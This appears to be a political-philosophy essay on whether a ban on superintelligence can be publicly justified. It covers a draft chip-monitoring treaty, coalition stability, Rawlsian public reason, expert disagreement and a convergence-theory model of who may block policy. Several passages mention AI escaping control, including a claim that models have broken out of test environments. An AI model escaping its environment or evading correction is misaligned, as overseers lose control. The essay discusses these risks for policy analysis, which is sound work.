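The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts from the October statement and sets out what a prohibition would involve. It would limit training runs and also control the AI chips that make large runs possible. Intelligence agencies and police would have to find the existing chips, and the parties would track every new one. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than sixteen H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and medium-sized companies as well as the largest laboratories. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips until engineers developed reliable ways to monitor them remotely.

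Limiting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computation. The treaty would therefore also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers would help enforce the ban. An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could add other powerful states. Countries that refused to join might face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their AI projects if necessary.

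Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the United States' technological lead. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian governments and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is worse, and they acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

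Each of these provisions could lose the coalition some members. A civil libertarian who signed the declaration because it protects free speech and privacy might object to the state deciding which mathematics people may publish. An American nationalist might refuse to share a council with China or to give up his country's lead. A government in Africa might ask why two rich powers should decide for everyone, especially since the September declaration promised not to widen the gap between countries in access to AI. The treaty's drafters would also have to decide whose support can end the prohibition, and coalition members would probably disagree about whether to require a majority in every country, a majority of humanity or only the consent of the governments on the council.

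People may still have signed in good faith. They could agree on a sentence without deciding what sacrifices they would accept to put it into effect, and most have had no occasion to say.

### If someone proved that superintelligence was safe

The coalition could come under strain if someone proved that superintelligence is safe, or if one party pulled ahead of the others before anyone had proved it. Rawls's stability test concerns only the second case, a change in power. But supporters who left because the safety condition had been met would still end the coalition, so it matters which supporters would leave.

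If scientists agreed that people could build a superintelligence and reliably correct it, Bengio and Russell would probably want to go ahead once the public agreed. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, might accept it too, since he opposes releasing such a system "until and unless" its developers know that it cannot escape human control.

Many others would have reasons to refuse. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that superintelligence would break the "operating system of human civilization" and thinks it completely unnecessary, because controllable tools could bring the benefits. A proof of control would address only part of his objection. Stephen Fry believes superintelligence would "by definition" be a power we could neither understand nor control. If he is right, nobody could meet the safety condition, and he has in effect signed a permanent ban. Michael Toscano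 of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families", and even a perfectly obedient machine could supplant people at work and at home.

The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA might have more reason to oppose superintelligence if it became safe than they do now. A safe superintelligence would go on sale as soon as the law allowed and would outperform teachers and actors at most cognitive tasks, while a dangerous one might never reach the market.

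The October poll suggests roughly how the public would divide. If everyone who answered "only once it is safe" then supported building, and the 16% who already wanted superhuman AI still did, about half of American adults would be in favour. The 30% who answered "never" would be against, and the rest would decide the outcome. Some of the 30% may have meant only that they did not believe anyone could make it safe, and proof that someone had could change their minds. But support from about half the public is hardly "strong public buy-in", so the coalition would have to decide how large a majority that phrase requires. Supporters of a permanent ban would want a very high threshold, and their former allies would suspect them of changing the requirement to keep the ban in place.

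A state that is well ahead might not keep to a prohibition, even if nobody has proved that superintelligence can be controlled. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing superintelligence, and proposes that Britain prohibit it at home and then build a coalition. The claim about states' interests is plausible as long as leaders believe that nobody could control superintelligence. But a president who thinks his own engineers can control it will see an enormous military and economic advantage, and may also fear that his rivals have reached the same conclusion.

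There is some evidence about how people behave in that position. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an earlier letter asking companies to pause the development of more powerful AI. O'Brien recalls that no major company did so, and that Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. One case does not prove much, and Musk may have believed that others would race anyway, but his case is relevant because he was one of the few signatories who could have broken the agreement.

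American voters might not restrain their government. In the June survey, 71% said AI policy should prioritize keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% preferred freedom for developers. Respondents to that question could not choose a joint prohibition, and 55% of those surveyed also supported working with other countries on safety standards. So voters might accept an agreement with China if they thought it kept them safe, but they would be much less likely to accept one that left the United States behind.

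A proof of safety could make this problem worse. Fear of losing control is the best reason rival states have for a mutual prohibition, because it applies to all of them whatever they think of one another. If scientists removed that fear, a controllable superintelligence would become the most valuable weapon a state could own, and the leading state would have a strong reason to claim that the conditions for lifting the prohibition had been met. It might cite its own public's support and ignore public opinion in other countries. States that had joined only out of fear would lose their reason to comply just when they had the most to gain from breaking the prohibition.

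### Whether the agreement would outlast scarcity

Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill give a more general reason to doubt that people who agree now will continue to agree. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, they ask whether future people will come to share an accurate view of what makes the future good. People with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and autonomy, as optimists often point out. But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that these goods are useful for almost any aim, so agreement about them reveals little about what people ultimately want.

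For example, one person thinks a good life consists of pleasure, and another thinks it consists of getting what one wants. Today both would build hospitals, since illness is bad on either view. With sufficiently advanced technology, they could pursue their aims directly. The first might create minds in a state of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires left, and the second would see little value in such lives. Their views would not have changed. They agreed earlier only because, with limited power, they had the same things to do first.

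Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have so far done very little moral reflection, and that their views could diverge as they do more. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers would let everyone reflect much more. People might also modify their own minds and bodies, which would give them more ways to diverge.

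This argument fits the coalition uncomfortably well. Its members agree that humanity should survive and remain in control of its future, but both are useful for almost any aim. An evangelical needs them to raise a family in the faith, and a transhumanist like Bostrom to explore new ways of living. If superintelligence were safe and could provide either future, they would want to use it very differently, and each might consider the other's use a disaster.

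But the argument is a bigger problem for how a prohibition ends than for the prohibition itself. While nobody has superintelligence, nobody can pursue final aims so directly, and survival remains useful to everyone. The coalition could therefore last for decades if the science stayed unsettled. The disagreement would start once people expected the prohibition to end, because each group would then want to influence what came next.

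Moorhouse and MacAskill offer their own partial reply, which MacAskill also summarises in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*. People who disagree about final aims can trade. Environmentalists might keep the Earth while utilitarians, who want to spread joy as widely as possible, settle distant galaxies, and both would get most of what they want. Groups could also create "hybrid goods", such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Superintelligence might make contracts impossible to break. MacAskill considers such trade the most likely way to get close to the best possible future. He also warns that some groups may want ever more resources, that others may use threats, and that a small group could seize so much power that it no longer needs to trade.

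Trade is a poor way to settle the dispute over whether to build superintelligence at all. An environmentalist and a utilitarian can divide the galaxy, but a similar division wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong for superintelligence to exist. She might settle for a region where people live without it, though she would depend on the machines outside, or on their owners, to respect the border. The contracts also need superintelligence to enforce them, so she would have to accept its being built before she could bargain.

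Rawls offers a better reply. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people will agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, which is a very demanding standard. Rawls expected people to agree only on fair terms for living together. He valued treating others as free and equal for its own sake, not just as a means to health or wealth. A citizen who shares this value will think it wrong to impose her preferred future on others, even when technology gives her more power to do so.

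One of the essay's own examples supports him. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and that most Mormons now disapprove of it. They use the case to show that people often agree because they benefit from conforming. But Mormons today face little such pressure and still disapprove. The church gave in to pressure, but its members came to believe that polygamy is wrong, which is how Rawls thought a truce could turn into a consensus.

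The example also shows that the change required years of pressure from a federal government far stronger than the Church, and that sincere disapproval came only with later generations. A prohibition on superintelligence would have to hold during a similar period, but no government can put that kind of pressure on the United States or China.

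## Which arguments about superintelligence public reason admits

A legislator who turns a statement into law has to defend it to people who never signed it, while those who signed can keep their reasons to themselves. Public reason is Rawls's account of how she should defend it. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls 1997) describes its structure, which she could use as a checklist. She would ask whether the question is fundamental, whether the duty to give public reasons applies to her, whether other citizens could reasonably accept her argument, and, if she has argued from her religion, whether she has also given public reasons for the same policy.

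### Whether superintelligence is a fundamental question

Rawls applies public reason only to constitutional essentials, such as the form of government and citizens' basic rights, and to matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income and opportunity. On other questions people may vote according to their comprehensive doctrines. *Political Liberalism* gives pollution control, national parks and funding for the arts as examples, so someone may vote for a park because she thinks wilderness is sacred.

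AI law can look much like pollution control. It sets technical limits that officials revise as the evidence changes, and a rule about how many chips a university may own is not a constitutional matter. But a superintelligence that nobody could correct might take final control away from citizens, and one that did most people's jobs would affect the distribution of income more than any tax law.

The right description depends on what one expects superintelligence to do, and people disagree about that. Some critics doubt that anyone can draw Rawls's line between fundamental and ordinary questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public reason, they argue that nearly every law affects somebody's rights or resources, and some of them would extend public reason to all uses of political power. For superintelligence, it seems sensible to treat the decision whether anyone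 may build it as fundamental and most of the technical rules as ordinary. Wrongly treating that decision as fundamental would only deny people a chance to vote according to their private doctrines, while wrongly treating it as ordinary could let a majority impose its doctrine on everyone in a matter that affects their basic rights.

### Who has to give public reasons

Rawls calls the duty to give public reasons the duty of civility. It applies to officials, candidates and the people who run election campaigns, and ordinary citizens fulfil it mainly by holding officials to it. It does not apply to what he calls the "background culture" of churches, universities, scientific societies and other associations, so Pope Leo can argue from the story of Babel without breaching it.

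Rawls does not mention companies, but they are presumably among the "associations of all kinds" that he places in the background culture. If so, a chief executive may decide to build superintelligence because he believes it is humanity's destiny, and he need not give anyone a better reason. This seems to exempt the people making the most important decision. In its announcement of the 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute complains that technology companies are going ahead without "broad public consent".

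One could extend the duty to give public reasons to private companies, since philosophers such as Charles Larmore and Thomas Nagel connect public reason with coercion, and private groups can coerce people too. But it isn't obvious that building superintelligence coerces anyone. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) consider a related charge, that companies illegitimately coerce people by choosing an AI system's values. They think anyone who makes this charge has to show that the values coerce the system's users, that this coercion is illegitimate, and that a democratic procedure would correct it where expert guidance could not. A company that builds superintelligence exposes people to a risk without ordering them to do anything, as a reckless driver does, and the law can stop reckless drivers without asking them for public reasons.

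Officials have no such exemption from the duty of public reason. A company relies on the state to enforce its contracts and to remove protesters who block the gates of its data centre. A legislature that makes no special rule for superintelligence has decided to use that power to support the builders, and it owes everyone else a justification. Rawls also counts "corporate oligarchy" among the political conceptions that are not liberal. If a few boards of directors were settling constitutional questions, better explanations from executives would not solve the problem. The duty does seem to apply to executives when they vote on the question or help run a candidate's campaign.

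### Reciprocity and the proviso

To meet Rawls's criterion of reciprocity, an official must sincerely believe that her reasons are sufficient. She must also believe that other citizens, as her equals, could reasonably accept those reasons without anyone manipulating them or exploiting their weaker position. They do not have to find her argument the best one. An engineer who is optimistic about AI can recognize "nobody knows how to correct such a system" as a serious objection even if he would still go ahead, but he has no reason to accept "scripture forbids it" unless he already believes in the scripture.

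Rawls's examples of the values that officials may use include several from the preamble to the United States Constitution, such as justice, the common defence, the general welfare and the blessings of liberty "for ourselves and our posterity".

Rawls's proviso allows anyone to bring a religious or secular doctrine into political debate at any time, as long as proper public reasons follow in due course. He leaves it to people's good sense to decide how soon that is, but he requires the public reasons to be sufficient for whatever the doctrine was supposed to support. Suppose a senator argues from Genesis that nobody should ever build superintelligence, and later adds that engineers cannot yet control it. Her second argument supports a ban only until engineers can control it, but she has asked for a permanent ban. To meet the proviso, she has to find a public reason that would still apply after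 engineers had proved they could control it, or else ask only for the conditional ban.

Rawls also allows people to argue from beliefs they don't share, which he calls reasoning from conjecture. An atheist could tell evangelicals that their own teaching about caring for creation supports waiting to build superintelligence, provided he doesn't pretend to believe that teaching himself.

### Arguments that officials can use

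Public reason easily admits the argument from extinction risk, since people need to be alive whatever else they value. Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential risk and equal political liberty* that the parties in Rawls's original position, who choose principles of justice from behind the veil of ignorance, would care greatly about reducing such risks. But an official could not use Bostrom's version of the argument, which gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, because it depends on a disputed theory about the value of merely possible people. She can appeal to the interests of people alive today and of the generations who will probably follow them. The argument is still powerful in this form, but it no longer outweighs every other consideration.

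Porter and Gibbons also conclude that the parties have reason to reject equal political liberty as a requirement of justice, because they doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk. A government could use the same reasoning to justify cancelling elections until the danger from AI had passed. Rawls could reply that every reasonable political conception gives basic liberties special priority, though that priority is hard to defend if keeping it really would mean that everybody dies.

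Concern about losing self-government is also a public reason, because it follows directly from the idea that free and equal citizens hold final power together. *Political Liberalism* requires rulers to justify themselves in terms citizens can assess. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that if people cannot follow a superintelligence's reasoning, its justifications are no longer public. Few people understand a central bank's models either, but they can elect a government that replaces the bankers. The argument is therefore much stronger against a superintelligence that nobody can overrule than against one that designs batteries under supervision.

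Public reason also permits officials to object to concentrated power, since a company or state that owned a superintelligence could make other people's political rights worthless. This argument could support a prohibition, public ownership or breaking up the companies. It also counts against some prohibitions, including the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would initially give the United States and China joint control of AI development everywhere.

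For Rawls, lost livelihoods raise a question of basic justice, because every citizen needs adequate means to use her freedoms. He also writes, in the 1996 introduction to *Political Liberalism*, that people without the opportunity for meaningful work lose their self-respect and their sense of belonging to society. Taxing the machines' owners to pay everyone an income would therefore not fully make up for lost jobs. An official can defend work as well as income on these grounds, but she cannot rely on the conservative Christian view that a household needs work to pass on from parents to children, because that view depends on a particular ideal of family life.

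People who want to build superintelligence have a good public reason too, because curing disease is part of the general welfare. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up beneficial AI capabilities, and an official who supports it must be able to justify that loss to someone who is dying. The official could say that patients may risk their own lives, for example by joining a drug trial, but that building superintelligence to find a cure would risk everyone else's lives as well. The patient might not be persuaded, but she could see that the argument is reasonable. If the patient argued instead that death is the greatest evil and that humanity must defeat it whatever the consequences, she would be appealing to a comprehensive doctrine.

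### Arguments that officials have to restate

Rawls gives secular philosophies no advantage over religions, so public reason excludes the argument from humanity's cosmic destiny as well as the argument that builders of superintelligence are "playing God". People with such views can often find a public argument close to their own, but it leaves out part of what they believe.

| Argument | Closest public argument | What restating it loses |
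|---|---|---|
| "Playing God": people have no right to make a mind greater than their own | People should not take irreversible steps that they do not understand | The objection disappears once people understand the step and know it is safe |
| The soul: a machine without one must not have authority over people | Anyone with power over citizens must answer to them | A soulless machine could have authority if people could hold it to account |
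| Cosmic destiny: intelligence ought to spread | New technology brings knowledge and prosperity | Citizens who prefer a modest future may refuse |
| Artificial successors: machine minds could be worth more than human ones | If machines became persons, the law should treat them fairly | There is no duty to create such machines, and no reason to let them replace anyone |

Some believers also use the argument from the soul to predict that machines will never truly think and so will never be dangerous. People can test part of this prediction by watching what machines do. An official may use the results, but she may not use the doctrine to answer questions the tests leave open.

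Arguments about machine successors are harder to judge. Rawls defines citizens by two moral powers, roughly the ability to act on fair terms of cooperation and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life, and he deliberately sets aside theories of human nature. *Artificial Persons* (2026) examines whether his political conception of the person could include nonhumans. Even if it could, that conception gives every citizen the same basic position, so nobody could use it to show that a machine's life is worth more than a human's.

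An official who restates her religious argument in public terms can still be honest. Rawls lets her keep her religious reason as long as she sincerely believes the public reason is sufficient. But she is being dishonest if she argues from safety while knowing that no evidence of safety would change her vote.

### What officials may say when experts disagree

The arguments from extinction and from cures both depend on predictions. Rawls lets officials appeal to the conclusions of science "when these are not controversial", and advises them to avoid elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. He writes much less about facts than about values, which Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, considers a common failing among liberals. Bellolio argues that officials owe people a justification for a coercive law's factual basis as well as its moral principles, partly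 because people's factual beliefs are often tied to their worldviews. He thinks officials may owe this justification even to someone who rejects a scientific consensus in good faith.

There isn't a consensus on superintelligence to reject. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Bengio chaired, found that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, others consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Scher and colleagues cite Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe, and an estimate of 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Evan Hubinger's 2026 estimate was more than 10%. Averaging these figures would be a mistake, because Amodei was talking about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, whereas Hubinger meant the death of every human within a decade.

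The differences greatly affect policy. Suppose again that superintelligence would prevent nearly all of the 60 million deaths each year, and that waiting would remove the danger completely. For someone who counts only people alive today and puts the risk of extinction at 20%, building now would kill 1.6 billion people on average, so a delay of up to about 27 years would save lives. At a risk of 0.1%, the average is eight million deaths, and any delay longer than about seven weeks would cost more lives than it saved. An official who bases a law on one of these figures is asking people to accept her guess.

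Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, reject the rule that officials may rely on a scientific claim if and only if scientists agree about it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments closed schools before scientists agreed that this worked, and they could hardly have waited. Tobacco companies paid researchers to keep people in doubt about lung cancer, which could have blocked regulation if laws had required consensus. Scientists can also agree too soon, for example when a drug company has funded most of the research on its own drug.

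Ward and Creel would instead ask whether a claim is accessible, meaning that it is justified by standards of evaluation that people share, or would share if they were better informed. Badano and Bonotti defend the same test in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*. It lets officials use a claim that some experts reject, provided the experts share common standards and disagree about how to weigh the evidence. Ward and Creel add that scientists can often make a claim accessible by hedging it. For example, researchers who disagree about whether a drug slows Parkinson's disease may all accept that it slows the disease in rodents by four to six weeks.

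Public reason works quite well for superintelligence. The claim that "there is a 20% chance that it kills everyone" depends on personal judgements about how to extrapolate from weaker systems. An official would do better to say that models have broken out of a test environment while pursuing a harmless goal, and that nobody has a proven method of preventing this in far more capable models. She would also have a stronger argument against executives who share the fear. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", so he can hardly object that a law based on this danger relies on a premise he could not accept.

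A remaining problem is that most people cannot check what experts tell them. Reid (2024), in *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?*, argues that theories of public justification tend either to make people defer to experts almost blindly or to allow nearly any factual claim. If engineers published a proof that a superintelligence was safe, most people could only repeat that the experts had approved it. Ward and Creel reply that it is enough if people could follow the methods after proper study. That may be true of vaccine trials, but it is much less certain for a proof about a mind that outperforms everyone, particularly if another AI system wrote the proof.

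### "Broad scientific consensus" and the burden of proof

Officials who want to restrict people usually have to show that the science supports the restriction. The Future of Life Institute's statement reverses this burden of proof by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably". Its defenders therefore don't have to prove that superintelligence would kill anyone. They can rely on the fact that scientists do not agree it would be safe, which both camps can accept.

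But scientists do not agree that it would be dangerous either, so an official needs another reason to put the burden of proof on the builders. She could compare superintelligence to a new medicine, which a company may not sell until it has shown that the medicine is safe enough. People who disagree about much else accept this rule. The case for applying it to superintelligence is stronger in that patients can refuse a medicine, while nobody could opt out of the effects of superintelligence. However, a drug company can run a small trial first, and the case is weaker if there is no safe way to run a small trial of a system that could escape.

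Rawls gives priority to a list of basic liberties and none to liberty as such, so he would not go as far as a builder who could answer that, in a free society, the burden always falls on whoever wants to restrict liberty. *Justice as Fairness* leaves the right to own means of production off the list. An official can therefore restrict large training runs for ordinary public reasons, such as safety. But freedom of thought is on the list, so she would need a much stronger case for the treaty's restrictions on research.

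Some philosophers would shift the burden even further. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes a method that assumes powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways people might survive. This assumption would fail as a premise for a law because many reasonable people reject it, but the method could be useful as an exercise. A regulator might ask a company which of these ways of surviving it is relying on and what evidence it has.

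The consensus condition is therefore a public standard in principle, but its word "safely" is partly a value judgement. Scientists may be able to say that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping, but they have no special authority to say whether that is low enough. It would be better for scientists to estimate the risk and for the public to decide what risk to accept. The statement's condition of "strong public buy-in" partly allows this.

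It is also unclear whose agreement counts. *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* defends a consensus rule but applies it only to experts in "well-functioning scientific institutions". If most of the people who understand the strongest systems work for the companies that want to sell them, their agreement might look too much like the drug company's. But excluding them would remove many of the people who know most. A better rule might require tests that independent scientists could repeat, whoever ran them first.

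Finally, it must be possible to meet the condition. Officials who agree with Stephen Fry that nobody could ever control superintelligence should openly defend a permanent ban.

### Whether public reason gives an answer

Critics often complain that public reason is incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry distinguishes between cases where it is indeterminate, because the permitted reasons are too few to settle the question, and cases where it is inconclusive, because they support several answers. Superintelligence is mainly an inconclusive case. Reasonable people can use the many available public reasons to defend licensed building, a conditional prohibition, or even no special rule, if they sincerely think that the danger is small and that existing law can deal with it. A permanent ban is harder to defend, because it needs a public reason that would still apply if superintelligence were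 proved safe. Job losses and concentrated power might provide one, but a government could probably deal with both in less drastic ways.

Rawls does not regard it as a failure when public reasons point in different directions. He expects people to vote for the balance of values they sincerely think most reasonable, and he considers the result legitimate even for those who think it wrong. The losers can keep arguing and try to win next time. His example is a Catholic who loses a vote on abortion.

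If a majority votes to build superintelligence and things go wrong, the minority may never be able to reopen the question. If the majority votes to wait, the other side can try again the following year, although that will be too late for people who die in the meantime. Micah Schwartzman and other defenders of public reason suggest that when the permitted reasons don't settle a question, people could postpone the decision if possible. But a conditional prohibition on superintelligence does just that, so this advice favours the side that wants to wait. Preferring to wait seems fair when the arguments are otherwise balanced, because a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than extinction. This doesn't help someone who thinks the arguments clearly favour one side.

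Rawls's answer also depends on having an electorate. A vote in one country might make a policy legitimate there, but it can't do so for people elsewhere who face the same risk and have no vote.

### Whether restraint is unfair to believers

Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Christian philosopher, objects to public reason as a whole. In *Religion in the Public Square* (1997), he argues that many believers think they have a religious duty to base their decisions about justice on their faith, so they cannot put it aside when they enter parliament. If the state asks them to do so, it interferes with the free exercise of their religion, while asking much less of people whose convictions already sound secular.

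In *Religious Conviction in Liberal Politics* (2002), Christopher Eberle agrees with Rawls that a believer who respects her fellow citizens should try hard to find reasons they can accept. But if she tries and fails, he thinks she may still support a law on religious grounds alone. Suppose a legislator believes that even a safe superintelligence would be an abomination, and has searched honestly for a public argument without finding one. Eberle would allow her to vote for a permanent ban, while Rawls would not.

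Rawls replies that he asks the same of everyone. He excludes utilitarianism and the belief in cosmic destiny along with Catholicism, and the proviso lets believers give their religious reasons in full. Believers also benefit from the restraint. If transhumanists held a majority in parliament, the same rule would prevent them from using Baptists' taxes to fund humanity's successors merely because they thought those successors more valuable than people.

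This reply is good but incomplete. Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, points out that Rawls never shows that citizens share the ideas from which he derives these restrictions. People who agree that everyone is free and equal may understand those words very differently, and a devout person might think she respects others best by telling them the whole truth. Rawls also admits that his principles do not affect all doctrines equally. If the public objections to superintelligence were one day met and the religious ones didn't count, builders could go ahead, and believers would have to live in a world they thought was wrong.

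The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas tries to share the burden more evenly between religious and secular citizens. In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006), he agrees with Wolterstorff that many believers can't be expected to separate their political reasoning from their faith. He would let citizens argue in purely religious terms, even if they have no secular arguments to offer, and require translation into generally accessible language only inside parliaments, courts and ministries. Secular citizens must help with the translation and accept that a religious argument may contain some truth. His favourite example is the belief that God made human beings in his image, which has helped people express the idea of equal human dignity.

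Under this arrangement, Elizabeta Kitanovich could campaign against AI as an idol without adding anything about safety. A legislator who agreed with her would have to put the objection in secular terms, perhaps that people should not hand over moral decisions to a machine that bears no responsibility for them. An atheist could vote for that version, and it captures much of Kitanovich's worry, but it leaves out God, and for an Orthodox Christian idolatry is first of all a wrong against God. Habermas also expects the legislator to keep her religious reasons out of the official record, which Wolterstorff thinks a believer may be unable to do. Defenders of the convergence view would remove this burden by letting people support a law for reasons that others do not share.

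## Agreement without shared reasons, and who may block a policy

If a legislator's only objection to superintelligence is religious, Rawls would ask her to support it with a public reason or drop it, and Habermas would ask her to translate it into secular language. On the convergence view, she may vote on the objection as it stands. Gerald Gaus and the political philosopher Kevin Vallier, who defend this view, think people can justify a law to one another without sharing any reason for it. But they set a stricter test for the law itself, accepting a coercive rule only if every member of the public has sufficient reason, by her own standards, to prefer it to having no rule.

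Vallier (2010), in *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, contrasts convergence with the consensus view, on which only shared reasons can justify coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, which Vallier also wrote, compares convergence to a market trade. Someone trades a few apples for another person's bananas, and both are better off, though neither needs to know why the other wanted the fruit.

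Convergence theorists limit what counts as a reason. Vallier requires a reason to be intelligible, which means that others can see why it is a reason for the person who gives it, by her own standards. An atheist can see why "only God may create a mind greater than ours" is a reason for a believer, because he can follow the theology without accepting it, but he could not see a shudder or an insult as a reason in this way.

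Rawls seems to have held both views, since his political conception starts from shared ideas but his overlapping consensus looks like convergence. Gaus built his theory on the overlapping consensus, while the British philosopher Jonathan Quong kept the shared reasons, which he thinks are enough to justify the law.

Convergence should suit a coalition like the one against superintelligence, whose members oppose it for such different reasons. But Gaus and Vallier also let people reject a rule for reasons nobody else shares, and one person's rejection is enough to block it.

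### Defeaters and the eligible set

Call the default d. It is what happens if the public adopts no rule. Write x >ᵢ y when member i, judging by her own values, ranks x above y. The eligible set is then

E(d) = { x : x >ᵢ d for every member i of the public }.

Member i has a defeater for proposal x if her values give her good reason to rank x below d. A single defeater removes x from the eligible set. Gaus also drops any proposal that everybody ranks below some other eligible proposal, since nobody would have a reason to choose it. He calls the remaining proposals the optimal eligible set.

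*Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State* (Gaus 2010) illustrates this with an example that *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?* (Lister 2011) reproduces. Alf, Betty, Charlie and Doris each have a different favourite among four possible laws, A to D. Betty and Doris think C would be worse than no law, and Alf thinks the same of D. All four prefer both A and B to no law, so both are eligible. It would be irrational for the four to end up with no law merely because they can't agree which of the two is better.

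People still have to choose one rule. In a 2011 debate collected in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Gaus mentions a constitutional umpire, a democratic vote, and a slow social process in which people adjust to one another until they settle on the same rule. The procedure only has to be reasonable, because requiring everyone to agree that it was the best one would raise the same problem again. For superintelligence, a vote or an umpire seems much better than slow adjustment, which takes time, though it also gives people the chance to recover from mistakes.

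### Five people and four policies

Suppose a public of five people must choose among no special rule (N), licensed building (L), a conditional prohibition (C) and a permanent ban (B). The Catholic personalist, who puts the dignity of each human person first, thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence. The secular humanist fears a power that people cannot correct, and the Buddhist fears a machine that feeds craving. The longtermist, who gives great weight to future generations, wants superintelligence eventually but is willing to wait. The transhumanist expects it to extend his life and suspects that the conditions in C would never be met.

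| Member | Ranking, best first | What this member blocks if the default is N | What this member blocks if the default is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic personalist | B, C, L, N | Nothing | C, L and N |
| Secular humanist | C, B, L, N | Nothing | L and N |
| Buddhist | C, B, L, N | Nothing | L and N |
| Longtermist | C, L, N, B | B | Nothing |
| Transhumanist | L, N, C, B | C and B | Nothing |
| **Eligible proposals** | | **L** | **None, so B stays** |

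If N is the default, the longtermist and the transhumanist both have defeaters for the permanent ban, and the transhumanist also has one for the conditional prohibition, so licensed building is the only undefeated policy. The humanist and the Buddhist rank the options the same way for quite different reasons, but their different reasons don't affect the result.

Licensed building is an odd winner, since only the transhumanist ranks it first and three of the others rank it third. The conditional prohibition would beat each of the other three policies by four to one in head-to-head majority votes, but it loses here because one person would rather have no rule than that one.

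Now suppose the transhumanist comes to prefer C to N, perhaps because he decides that an unregulated race would probably kill him before it produced any cures. His ranking is now L, C, N, B. C would then join L in the eligible set and win a vote between them by four to one. The policy would change from licensing to prohibition only because the transhumanist swapped his second and third choices.

This gives supporters of a prohibition a good reason to write it with him in mind. They could state which tests would count as proof of safety and set a date for reviewing the evidence. They might also offer him public money for research on ageing, but it is less clear that Gaus would let this count in the prohibition's favour. Gaus wants people to judge laws separately unless the laws strongly affect one another, so they would judge a smoking ban and a corn subsidy separately. A review date is part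 of the prohibition, while the research money looks more like a payment for the objector's consent.

Andrew Lister, a political theorist, shows that such packaging affects which policies people can block. If people have to compare every tax with no tax, a libertarian can block each welfare programme in turn. But if they compare whole systems of property law with having no property law, he has to accept some system, and a fairly egalitarian one may be eligible. Lister also points out that people could compare a more coercive rule with a less coercive one instead of with no rule. If a prohibition is more coercive than a licence, the transhumanist could then block C even after changing his mind about N, because he still prefers L. But it isn't obvious how to measure coercion, since a licence lets some people build but requires officials to supervise them for as long as they do.

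The example also leaves out the accelerationist, who ranks N first. If he joins the public, he has a defeater for licensed building too, so no proposal is eligible and there is no rule. New members can remove proposals from the eligible set but cannot add any, and a rule about superintelligence concerns eight billion people. Critics call this the empty set objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most powerful objection to public justification.

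Gaus replies that living without shared rules is so bad that most people will accept rules they think far from ideal. This is convincing for property or personal safety, but less convincing here, because ordinary law continues under N and an accelerationist may think it provides all the order he needs. He might accept a national licence if he otherwise expected dozens of conflicting local ones, but he has no such reason if he expects to be left alone.

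### Where the burden of justification falls

If the default is B, so that nobody may build until everyone has sufficient reason to accept it, the personalist blocks both L and C. The humanist and the Buddhist also block L but would accept C. Neither L nor C is eligible, so the ban stays, even though only one of the five ranks it first and two rank it last.

The same thing would happen if C or L were the default, because each is someone's first choice and that person would have a reason to refuse every alternative. The only change all five would accept is from N to L. In this example, the outcome under unanimity therefore depends almost entirely on which policy people treat as the default.

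Many liberals would choose N because they think people have to justify interfering with others, but not minding their own business. Vallier calls this the Liberty Principle and traces it to the philosophers Stanley Benn and Joel Feinberg. People are normally free to do research and to trade, and a prohibition threatens them with prison for doing so. N also protects minorities. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone builds. If the Muslims buy land for a mosque, they will probably lose the vote. If building needed unanimous approval, one hostile neighbour could stop them.

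Masley uses this argument to defend people who want to build and use AI that many of their neighbours dislike. But he accepts that some dangers give other people a say. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours have nuclear weapons, and he worries that AI could impose existential risks "that citizens never signed up for".

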